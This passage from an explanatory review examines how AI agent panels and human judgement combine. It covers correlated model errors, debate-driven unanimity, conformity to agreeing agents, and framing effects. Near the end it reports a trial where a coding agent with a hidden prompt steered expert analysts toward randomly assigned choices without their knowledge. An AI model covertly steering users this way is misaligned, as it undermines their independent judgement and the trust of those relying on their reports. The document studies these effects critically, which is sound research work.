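By this formula, even an unlimited number of such models would count as only about 2.6 votes. Choosing models from different developers barely helped, since their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same developer. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes didn't solve the problem either, and the best single model did about as well as, or better than, all nine together.

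On the 319 of 1,000 questions where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, with the same individual error rates, their unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. To justify disagreeing with a unanimous panel on questions like these, the executive would therefore need to be right about 91% of the time, which is demanding but possible. Almost no one could reach the 99.98% needed if the errors were independent.

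Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This may be too high, because the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and a human majority defined the right answer. Still, it suggests why adding a person could help more than adding a tenth model, even if the model is more accurate.

### Voting before the agents confer

Discussion makes the correlation worse. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, model an agent as inferring an underlying idea θ from the question and from the answers it has read, then responding on the basis of that idea. The weight it gives an idea is a product:

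P(θ) × P(question | θ) × P(answer 1 | θ) × … × P(answer n | θ)

If each of five answers fits a wrong idea twice as well as the right one, together they multiply the wrong idea's relative weight by 2⁵ = 32. The agent counts them as independent evidence, although all five may come from the same gap in training data. Estornell and Liu prove that, in this model, the expected accuracy of the final answers falls as more agents share a misconception. A human remark would add one more factor to the product, so it would have to fit the right idea 32 times better than the wrong one to cancel the other five.

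Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how quickly disagreement disappears. Seven models from seven developers judged whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then in three rounds in which each saw the other six verdicts and short extracts of the reasoning. For 291 pieces of code, every model gave a readable verdict in every round. Among these, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

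Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 pieces of code, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and the models were unanimous on all of them, so disagreement could no longer help a person find the errors.

Shu then tested an outside vote, cast by a program that ran each piece of code on a fifth of its test cases. The program's vote replaced each model's vote in turn, giving 2,037 possible replacements per round. Replacing one vote out of seven can change the result only when the split is four to three. The outside vote changed eight results before the discussion, all for the better, and none in any later round.

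The benefit was small, since the eight corrections concerned only two pieces of code. But the 291 pieces were unusually easy, because models often failed to give a readable verdict on contested code and Shu had to drop those cases. Across all 600 pieces in the study, 16% began with a four-to-three split. The majority was right on 65.3% of those, compared with 85.5% of the rest. A human voter could have helped most on the split cases, if she was right more than 65.3% of the time.

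No person took part, but an extra vote counts the same in a majority whoever casts it. If the executive wants to vote, she should do so after the agents give their separate first answers and before they read each other's. Even asking them to think again can remove her chance to change the result. In Shu's experiment, asking the models for a second look, without telling them anything about the other models, produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. She can still introduce a new fact later, because a fact can change several agents' answers at once.

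### Calling a person when agents disagree

If a human vote helps most when the agents are split, a system could ask for one only then. *Position* (2025), subtitled "Human Don't need to Know the Answer to Help", argues that this works even with people who couldn't solve the problem themselves. A language model summarises the agents' disagreement as a choice between two options, the person picks one by intuition, and her choice steers the rest of the debate. This is very close to a live interjection and takes little of the person's time.

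With two equally good agents, the proposal would raise the score from 80% to 81.6% if the person's intuition is right on 55% of splits. With three, the intuition would have to beat a two-to-one majority that is right 80% of the time. An uninformed guess is unlikely to do that unless the agents share a mistake that is obvious to a layperson. If the summary's wording favours one side, the person may just repeat the summarising model's preference. A fair test would also include debates steered by coin tosses, because drawing the agents' attention to the disputed point might improve their answer whichever option the person picks.

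*When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) applies the idea to hate speech, where people disagree about values as well as facts. Five agents running on one model voted on whether to keep or remove each of 600 social media posts that human annotators had already rated. Each agent stressed a different concern, such as preventing harm, free expression or legal standards. The annotators' ratings varied about twice as much for posts that split the agents (an average spread of about 0.77) as for posts on which the agents agreed (about 0.40).

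Wawer and Chudziak expected the best signal for human review to be agents that reason alike but reach different verdicts. Posts with this pattern had the widest spread of human ratings, at 0.81, but the difference from posts where both reasoning and verdicts differed, at 0.76, was not statistically significant. Using both verdicts and reasoning to route posts to human review scored 0.55 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with 0.50 for using differences in reasoning alone. However, using reasoning alone caught more of the contested posts, about 92%.

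The rule would also create a lot of work, because it sends every split to a person. Here that means 446 of the 600 posts, although the sample deliberately included more contested posts than a platform would normally see. Nobody reviewed the posts after the agents had flagged them, so the experiment shows that agents' splits predict human disagreement, but it did not test whether human review improves the decision. Improvement is hard to define on a question of values, because the reviewer is choosing between defensible positions and an 80% or 65% chance of being right has no clear meaning. Partly for this reason, Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, argue against treating less disagreement as the goal.

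A person who sees only the cases where the agents disagree will miss any mistake that all the agents share, as will the expert who speaks only when an agent asks.

### Human-AI combinations on average

So far, the case for human votes rests mostly on arithmetic and on tests without people. The average result from the many experiments on people working with AI is discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, human-AI combinations did better than the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.23.

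*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to that study, finds the same pattern with more data. Across 1,955 results, human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the human or AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The 2024 figure lies inside that interval, so the new result doesn't suggest that combinations have got worse. Results vary enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

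Much of the variation in the 2024 data depends on whether the human or the AI was more accurate alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when the human was more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. The log-odds rule suggests why. In the usual experiment, the AI gives advice and the person decides, so a person whose vote should have a weight of 0.62 can overrule an AI whose vote should have a weight of 1.39. She overrules it wrongly more often than rightly, which makes the combination less accurate than the AI alone.

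The type of task matters too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in decision tasks, gains in creating content, and no clear effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Drafting a launch plan is partly creative, so the executive's input may help more there than when she predicts whether partners will sign. However, the evidence doesn't closely match her situation, because most of the 2024 data concern classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, rather than groups of agents that talk to each other.

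People may also do badly because most experiments don't tell them how they did. To weigh her own judgement against the agents', the executive needs to know how often each has been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants no feedback. Human–AI combinations tended to beat both the person and the AI alone in studies that gave feedback along with the AI's explanations, and to fall short in studies that gave explanations without feedback. This compares different studies, so other differences between them may explain the result.

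### Pooling answers that nobody has discussed

People's and AI's answers can also be combined without either seeing the other's. Medicine has the best evidence for this. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that pooled lists from as few as two physicians beat individual physicians. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) added five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online training platform.

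Each physician or model supplied a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A diagnosis in position *r* earned 1/*r* points, multiplied by a weight that reflected how accurate its source had been on a separate set of cases. All physicians shared one weight, because many had answered too few cases to be weighted individually. The program then added up the points for each diagnosis.

In an invented example, two models each have a weight of 1 and a physician has a weight of 0.8. A first place earns the full weight and a second place earns half. One model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second. The other ranks bronchitis first and the clot second, so the three diagnoses tie at 1 point each. The physician ranks the clot first, which raises it to 1.8 points, and it wins although neither model ranked it first.

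Adding one physician improved the results of every model and of the five models combined, even though the combined models outperformed 85% of individual physicians. Adding a physician helped because physicians and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When two models were both wrong, they were also more likely to name the same wrong disease than a model and a physician who were both wrong.

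Zöller and colleagues think the improvement is probably an upper bound for real clinics. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, so few involved everyday illnesses. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them gained least from adding a physician, so stronger models would probably gain even less.

Independence alone doesn't guarantee a gain, however. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a procedure in which one person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. With independent errors, its accuracy is

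h·m + h²(1 − m) + h·m(1 − h)

where *h* is each person's accuracy and *m* the AI's. The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With people at 65% and the AI at 80%, the result is 78.7%. A majority of three such people would score 71.8%, but the AI alone would score 80%.

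Berger and colleagues got the same result when they applied the procedure to six existing sets of human and AI judgements on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. On all six, the procedure was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but less accurate than the AI alone. It needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the majority vote. By the log-odds rule, an AI that is right 80% of the time (1.39) should outvote two people who are each right 65% of the time (1.24 together), but the procedure lets the two people win. Berger and colleagues accept the lower accuracy so that at least one human approves every decision.

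Zöller's physicians didn't lower the models' accuracy in this way. Weighting by accuracy helped in most cases, but the pooled answers generally beat individual models and physicians even with equal weights. The open-ended question probably matters more than the weighting. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. With thousands of possible diseases, wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses while correct ones agree, so a fairly weak judge can add support to the correct diagnosis without adding much to any wrong one.

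Pooling also keeps answers that a discussion might have removed, because a correct answer still gets points when only a minority lists it. If a physician had first read five models' confident arguments for the wrong disease, she might have dropped the right one from her list. The models might also have talked each other out of the right one.

The drawback of pooling votes is that it leaves out the reasons behind them. Suppose the three agents have each voted for a national launch, assuming a budget of 100 million, and the executive, who knows the budget is now 40 million, votes for a regional one. The pooled vote is then three to one for a plan the company can't afford. If she instead tells the agents about the cut and asks each for a new answer before it sees the others', they can use what she knows without first conforming to one another.

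## What does agreement among AI agents do to the person who joins them?

When AI agents agree, a person is more likely to drop her own answer for theirs, and the effect is about as strong when the agents are wrong as when they are right. A single dissenting agent weakens this effect, but it also makes her less likely to accept good advice. These effects are clearest on questions of fact. On questions of value the evidence conflicts, and some people hold their original view more firmly when the agents agree.

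### Unanimous and split panels

The most detailed figures come from Tsuchiya and Baba, whose participants took advice from one, three or five AI advisors. Each participant made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. The advisors were decision trees, simple programs that predict by applying a series of tests, and GPT-4o explained each tree's predictions in plain language. Every tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%, while participants were right 64% of the time on average before seeing any advice.

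People were more accurate with three advisors than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 70.6% with one advisor and 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. Accuracy with five advisors was not significantly higher than with one on any task.

The level of agreement mattered more than panel size. The table covers three-advisor panels and only cases where the person's first answer differed from the majority's.

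| Task | Accepted right advice, panel unanimous | Accepted right advice, panel split 2–1 | Resisted wrong advice, panel unanimous | Resisted wrong advice, panel split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

On the income task, people accepted unanimous advice in 90% of cases when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. On the other two tasks, they followed wrong unanimous panels slightly more often than right ones. They showed almost no ability to tell the two apart, though the gaps are too small, and the rates varied too much between participants, to conclude that people prefer bad advice. When one advisor dissented, people followed the majority less often whether it was right or wrong, so the dissent did little to help them tell good advice from bad.

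People in Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments went along with the group on about 32% of the trials where it was unanimously wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses that figure as the human baseline for a similar test on language models. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gave up a right answer in 58% to 79% of cases when the panel was unanimously wrong. But their questions were much harder than comparing lines, and someone who is right 64% of the time has good reason to doubt her answer.

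Following a unanimous panel can still be a good policy, because unanimous panels are right more often than split ones. If three advisors were independent and each right 70% of the time, their unanimous answers would be right 93% of the time. A two-to-one or three-to-two majority would be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single advisor.

People followed the majority in these splits less often than they followed a single advisor. On the income task, people who disagreed with a single advisor switched to its answer 54% of the time, compared with 44% for a two-to-one majority and 30% for a three-to-two majority. The order was the same on the other two tasks. Seeing advisors disagree seems to have made people discount the whole panel. After a three-to-two split, their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones on any task, while after a four-to-one split, accuracy improved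 on all three.

A unanimous panel of three also raised participants' confidence by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 6, while a split panel lowered it by about 0.2. Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisors faces, names and a conversational tone in a test with another 88 people, but this made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

This differs from a live deliberation because the advisors never conferred. Three agents that had persuaded each other to agree would give the executive weaker evidence than three that had agreed independently.

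### Why three agreeing agents are not three witnesses

Agreement is weaker evidence when the agents share their mistakes, as Kohli's nine models did. Agents built on similar models have learned from much of the same text, and in a company they may well be reading the same sales file. Calling one agent "finance" and another "legal" changes what each focuses on but doesn't give them different training or different facts. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, arguing that because anyone can set up several agents on the same data, the number of agents holding an opinion need not be related to its accuracy.

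Agents running on the same model can give similar answers before they exchange a word. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and agents each describe the same abstract shape. The agents all ran on one model, and their first descriptions were far more alike than the humans' were. A person who met several of these agents in a row could easily have mistaken that model's habits for a growing consensus.

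### Opponents and dissenters in a group chat

Unlike Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, a person in a discussion can read the agents' arguments and answer them. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people from the UK and the US into group chats with three GPT-4o agents. Each person discussed one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one question of value, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip.

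Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through four cycles of messages from the agents and updated both numbers after each cycle. The agents took positions relative to the participant's first answer, under one of three conditions:

- All three agents opposed the participant throughout (41 people).
- One agent opposed the participant and two supported her throughout (43 people).
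- One agent opposed her at first, a second switched to its side in the third cycle and the last followed in the fourth (43 people).

The table gives the average change in opinion after the fourth cycle, calculated from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model. "Distance" is the size of the change regardless of direction, while movement towards the opposing view is positive in "net shift".

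| | Three opponents | One dissenter | Spreading dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question: distance | 39.5 | 28.5 | 24.2 |
| Factual question: net shift | 16.2 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| Value question: distance | 15.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| Value question: net shift | 5.2 | −2.2 | −2.1 |

On factual questions, people facing three opponents moved further than both other groups, by statistically significant margins. On value questions, all three groups moved almost the same distance. Lee and Lee interpret the factual result as conformity to a majority, but the net shifts make that doubtful. Three opponents moved people a net 16.2 points towards the opposing view and one dissenter moved them 13.7, a difference well within chance. People facing three opponents moved 39.5 points on average but ended up only 16.2 points closer to the agents, so they must also have moved a good deal in the other direction.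 Three opponents therefore made opinions less stable, but the experiment does not show that they were more persuasive than one dissenter.

The third condition helps show how noisy the results are, because during the first two cycles it was identical to the second, with one agent opposing the participant and two agreeing with her. By the end of the second cycle, people had moved 22.2 points on factual questions in one group and 15.2 in the other, a gap of 7 points that can only be chance. The final gap of 11 points between people facing three opponents and people facing one therefore seems less reliable. But the two identical groups averaged about 19 points after two cycles, compared with 29 for people facing three opponents, so the larger movement is probably real. The agents' later switches had little visible effect on how far people moved.

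Watching dissent spread among the agents may have made people more confident. On factual questions, people who saw this ended about 28 points more confident than they began, compared with 14 points for those who saw a single agent dissent throughout. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has produced any. In this study, dissent spread because the program changed the agents' instructions on schedule, not because of new evidence. The people who gained the most confidence had also changed their opinions least.

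The design limits what the experiment can show about a real panel. The agents opposed participants whether they were right or wrong, so the agents' agreement was no evidence of who was right, and Lee and Lee measured how far people's opinions moved but not whether they ended up correct. Three opponents also supply more arguments than one, so any effect of their number could come from the added arguments. The experiment is closer to a live discussion than Tsuchiya and Baba's because people typed messages to several agents at once, but nothing they typed could change an agent's position.

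### Watching an agent change its mind

In the third condition, participants saw agents who had been on their side switch to the other. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) studied a friendlier version, in which an agent starts out as sceptical as the person and is then persuaded.

In one study, 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with an agent that tried to persuade them. For three-quarters of the participants, a second agent called Yuu joined the discussion as someone else to be persuaded. In two groups, Yuu raised objections for two turns and accepted the advice in the third turn. In another group, Yuu never accepted it. Some participants also chatted with Yuu about everyday habits beforehand.

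People's acceptance of the advice jumped in the same turn that Yuu gave in, but didn't rise significantly at that point when Yuu remained unconvinced. On a five-point scale, intentions to eat well rose by 0.625 points more among people whose Yuu gave in than among those whose Yuu held out.

The title claims more than the comparison with the control group supports. A persuaded Yuu did not produce significantly more attitude change than having no Yuu, while an unconvinced Yuu produced significantly less, by 0.358 points. The most reliable effect in the study is therefore that a sceptical companion reduces attitude change, which fits the reluctance that one dissenting advisor caused in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels.

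The jump in the third turn is also weaker evidence than it seems. Participants rated their own messages after the conversation, when they could see the whole exchange, and may have adjusted their ratings to fit Yuu's change of heart. The study also recorded only what people said they would like to eat, not what they ate. Still, the situation resembles a deliberation in which one agent concedes to another in front of the person. If the marketing agent drops its objection in round two, the executive may feel that her own objection has been dealt with, even though the agent may only have gone along with the others.

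### When agents outnumber people

In the studies discussed so far, the agents followed a script and only the person could change position. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, both could adapt, and the share of AI agents in the group varied from none to three-quarters.

The 24 players in each group all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, a program paired the players at random. Both members of a pair wrote one sentence describing the figure, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Players earned more money for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not which partners were. Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity between all the players' descriptions in the last round.

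| Share of AI agents | Humans | Agents | Final consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 |

Chen and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. With a few agents, the group agreed 8.0% more than humans alone did, and the agents tended to move towards the humans' way of describing the figure. With one-third or one-half agents, consensus fell by 23.1% and 14.5% respectively, because neither side fully adapted to the other. With three-quarters agents, the group agreed strongly again, but this time the humans moved towards the agents.

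The two groups that reached strong consensus described the figure differently. The group with three agents settled on comparisons to something familiar, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". The group with eighteen agents listed parts, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Descriptions were scored from 0 to 1 for how much they likened the figure to a real thing, and the average was 0.80 in the group with three agents and 0.05 in the group with eighteen. Someone looking only at the level of agreement would have rated the two groups about equally successful.

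The agents' influence on vocabulary was visible well before they formed a majority. Chen and colleagues report that agents making up one-third of the group contributed 60.7% of the final words. The figure is easy to misread, because it adjusts for the size of each side. For each word in the final vocabulary, they counted how often agents (*a*) and humans (*h*) used it in the first three rounds after it appeared, then divided each count by that side's share of the players:

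score = (a / share of agents) / (a / share of agents + h / share of humans)

A score of 50% means the average agent and the average human used the word equally often, so 60.7% means the average agent used it about one and a half times as often. In a group with twice as many humans as agents, agents therefore accounted for roughly 44% of the early uses, which is more than their one-third share of the group but not a majority. The same kind of score for ideas was only about 36%, so at that point the humans had more influence in deciding what the figure looked like. With 75% agents, the score for ideas reached 100%.

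Part of the agents' influence came from their consistency. They began close together and changed their wording less than the humans did, which gave everyone else a stable position to move toward. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agents in the one-third condition with a smaller model that could not keep its wording steady, consensus rose from 0.53 to 0.725 and the agents' influence on the ideas shrank. The proportions of agents at which a group shifts from one regime to another therefore depend on the model, so the result does not make one-third a general danger zone.

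The participant numbers suggest an even more basic problem, which is that each condition had only one group of 24. Players in a group copy one another, so a group behaves more like one observation than like 24, and a lucky early description can spread through the whole group. Another all-human group might have scored 0.60 or 0.80. The 75% condition, which is the closest to one executive among three agents, had only six people. The three regimes are therefore a hypothesis that needs many more groups to test.

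The game also paid people to match their partners, and there was no correct description, so once most partners were agents, the way to earn money was to move towards the agents' wording. In a questionnaire afterwards, people in the 75% group agreed less with their group's final description than people in the 12.5% group did. They had adopted the agents' wording without being convinced that it was good, which the final round alone would not have shown.

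### Evidence or pressure?

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished between taking a group's view as evidence and going along with it to avoid standing apart. The difference affects what a designer should do. If people treat the agents' agreement as evidence, telling them that the agents share a model should help. If they feel pressure to agree, they may give in even if they know this.

Song and colleagues argue that agreement among agents puts social pressure on the person. They analysed 93 people who discussed whether self-driving cars should be on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. Each person talked with one, three or five agents, which took the person's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. The agents delivered the same arguments in every condition, so more agents did not mean more content. Lee and Lee's experiment lacks this important control.

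Three agents who disagreed with a person moved her opinion 0.51 points towards theirs on a six-point scale. A single agent giving the same arguments moved it 0.16 points the other way. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. People reported feeling more obliged to agree when several agents opposed them. On a seven-point scale, their average ratings were about 3.8 for three or five agents and 2.9 for one. One participant compared the five agents to a school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly with the number of agents.

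Song and colleagues conclude that people see several AI agents as one source repeating itself, so the agents' agreement adds pressure but not credibility. If so, people would be judging the agents' independence quite well but still giving in to the pressure.

Tsuchiya and Baba dispute the first half of this. They cite participants' comments that the majority seemed more correct, and in some conditions people who thought the AI more intelligent also switched to its answer more often. They suggest that the topic explains the difference, because people care about fitting in on social issues but about being accurate on predictions with a right answer. Their correlations are weak evidence, since only three of the 18 they tested were significant and about one would be expected by chance. Participants' ratings of pressure are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 6, average ratings stayed between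 1.1 and 1.6, and they were no higher for five advisors than for one.

On balance, the evidence account fits questions of fact better. In Lee and Lee's experiment, the line-up of agents affected how far people moved on factual questions but made no difference on questions of value, where pressure to fit in should have had the clearest effect. Song and colleagues' data also support the pressure account less well than their conclusion suggests. People with five agents reported at least as much pressure as people with three, but only those with three shifted significantly more than people with one. Participants also gave their final opinions in a survey after the conversation, when they no longer had a group to please.

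The questionnaire is another reason for doubt. To measure informational influence, Song and colleagues asked people to rate statements such as "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)". Someone could agree because she felt pressured, or disagree because she didn't notice that the agents' agreement had swayed her. We can therefore learn little from a flat result on this measure about whether people treated the agents' opinions as evidence.

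Some people do feel pressure from software, however. When Song and colleagues asked participants directly, 1 person in the one-agent group said they had felt pressure to agree, compared with 4 in the three-agent group and 6 in the five-agent group. Several of them said the discussion had singled them out. The host agent had announced that the other agents all agreed, and one participant said this made them feel like an outsider for a moment. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisors never spoke to each other or commented on who agreed with whom, which may be why their participants felt so little pressure. A deliberation in which agents praise each other's points and a moderator announces a consensus is closer to Song and colleagues' set-up.

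Participants in the five-agent group were about seven years younger on average than those in the other two groups, and within the five-agent group, younger participants reported more pressure. Age could therefore explain part of the difference in reported pressure between the five-agent and one-agent groups.

A better test would show all participants the same unanimous panel and tell half the participants that the agents all run on one model with the same documents. This warning should make the panel less influential if people treat agreement as evidence, but should change little if they are responding to group pressure. None of these experiments included such a comparison.

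### People who harden their view

Some people move away from the agents, which doesn't show in averages. Lee and Lee grouped their participants by how their opinions changed over the four cycles. On factual questions with three opponents, 10 of 41 people moved steadily towards the agents, 7 strengthened their original view and 24 went back and forth. With one dissenter, 14 of 43 moved towards the opposing view, a higher share than with three opponents. On value questions, 7 of the 41 people facing three opponents strengthened their original view, as did 18 of the 43 in each of the other two conditions. However, people in those two conditions had agents on their side for at least part of the discussion, and that support may explain why their views strengthened.

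Participants gave some reasons in their written comments. When the agents sounded repetitive or ignored what the person had said, people often inferred that the agents were coordinating and held to their own position. Some who had two agents on their side dismissed them as "yes-men" and found the lone dissenter more independent. When agents switched sides without explaining why, some people became more confident in the emerging view, while others correctly suspected that the switch had been arranged, since the program determined when the agents switched.

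Song and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weaker effect of five agents: reactance, which is resistance to persuasion that feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose. Participants may have found three agents persuasive but felt ganged up on by five. The study did not measure reactance, and with about 30 people per group, the difference between three and five agents could also be noise.

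Agents that agree with a person can also make that person's view more extreme. When Song and colleagues' agents took the person's side, people with five agents moved 0.58 points further from the middle of the scale, and people with three moved 0.13. For an executive who already leans towards a national launch, five agents that agree with her may be a greater risk than five that object, because nothing in the exchange would prompt her to resist.

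If agents press a person to drop a view and she holds it more strongly instead, they have still influenced her, so she isn't judging independently. Lee and Lee point out that someone could exploit this reaction to strengthen a person's belief by having agents attack it with obviously extreme objections.

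## How far does an AI's framing set the human's conclusion?

When several answers are defensible and a person has no firm view yet, an AI's framing can largely determine what they conclude. Some of this influence comes before the AI recommends anything, from which options it lists, which it puts first, what evidence it summarises and what it will do if nobody objects.

Suppose the moderator agent sends the executive a summary after round two. It lists two options for a national launch, one with heavy advertising and one through retail chains. Waiting a year isn't on the list, so she will consider it only if she thinks of it herself. The advertising plan comes first, which makes the retail plan look like a departure from it. The summary gives a sales forecast for each plan but leaves out the margin of error. It ends with a notice that the agents will cost the advertising plan next unless she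 objects, so that plan moves forward if she is too busy to reply. Checking the summary for mistakes wouldn't reveal any of these influences, because every sentence in it could be true.

### The anchoring index

Psychologists measure the pull of a first number by giving two groups different anchors and comparing their estimates:

anchoring index = (mean estimate after high anchor − mean estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

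Suppose the finance agent opens with 100 million for one group of executives and 40 million for another, and each executive then estimates what the launch should cost. If the average estimates are 76 million and 52 million, the anchoring index is (76 − 52) / (100 − 40) = 0.4, so each extra million in the agent's opening figure adds 400,000 to the average estimate. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchor did. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index, calculated with medians instead of means, is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

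A high index can be consistent with good judgement. Any movement towards the wheel's random number was a mistake, but the finance agent's figure presumably reflects some knowledge of costs. An executive who knows less should move towards it, unless the agent chose it to sway her, as a debater might. The index also compares one anchor with another, so it doesn't show what people would have said without any figure.

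### An agent with a hidden preference

The best evidence on framing in professional work comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, to do an analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

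The client was a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. It was looking for a rise in productivity of about 3% to 4%, but it hadn't said what it meant by productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

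| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method | Compare farms, adjusting for differences between them | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Close the service | Extend it |

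Both options in each row are defensible, but they can give different results. For example, if the advisers taught farmers to grow the same crop with less fertiliser, yield per unit of cost would rise but yield per hectare would not. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

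For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden prompt told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it. None of the analysts knew or guessed that the prompt existed.

On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent opposed it, she switched in 60% of cases, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with her. The agent's influence did not reliably vary with experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

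The agent influenced the analysts mainly by arguing for one option and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might prefer the other. The German site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), reports that the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

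The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. It shifted the choice between closing and extending the service by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to close or extend, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. In a hypothetical case, one analyst's earlier choices might lead to an estimate of 5% and another's to 2%. If the threshold lies between them, the two analysts would make different recommendations even if no one pushed them at the last step. The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis of at most 50 recommendations, though, so it may well be lower in another sample.

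### Did the analysts know?

Afterwards, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These figures don't establish that the analysts were unaware of where their views came from. Someone asked to justify a method normally gives reasons for it, not the name of whoever suggested it. An analyst who had learned the same argument from a textbook probably wouldn't have mentioned the textbook either. Some of the agent's arguments were presumably standard ones that an analyst might have given without its help, although the near-verbatim repetition is harder to explain that way.

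The 15% matters more for the people who read the analyst's report. A board member who sees four well-argued choices cannot know that a coin flip could have reversed most of them. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

### Measuring influence without a right answer

The usual measures of overreliance need a right answer, and here neither option was wrong. Agreement between analyst and agent would have shown little by itself, because both might have learned to prefer the same method from the same textbooks. But a coin flip decided which method each agent favoured, so the analysts whose agent favoured yield per hectare differed only by chance from those whose agent favoured yield per unit of cost. If the two groups' choices differ by more than chance would produce, the agent's lean is the cause.

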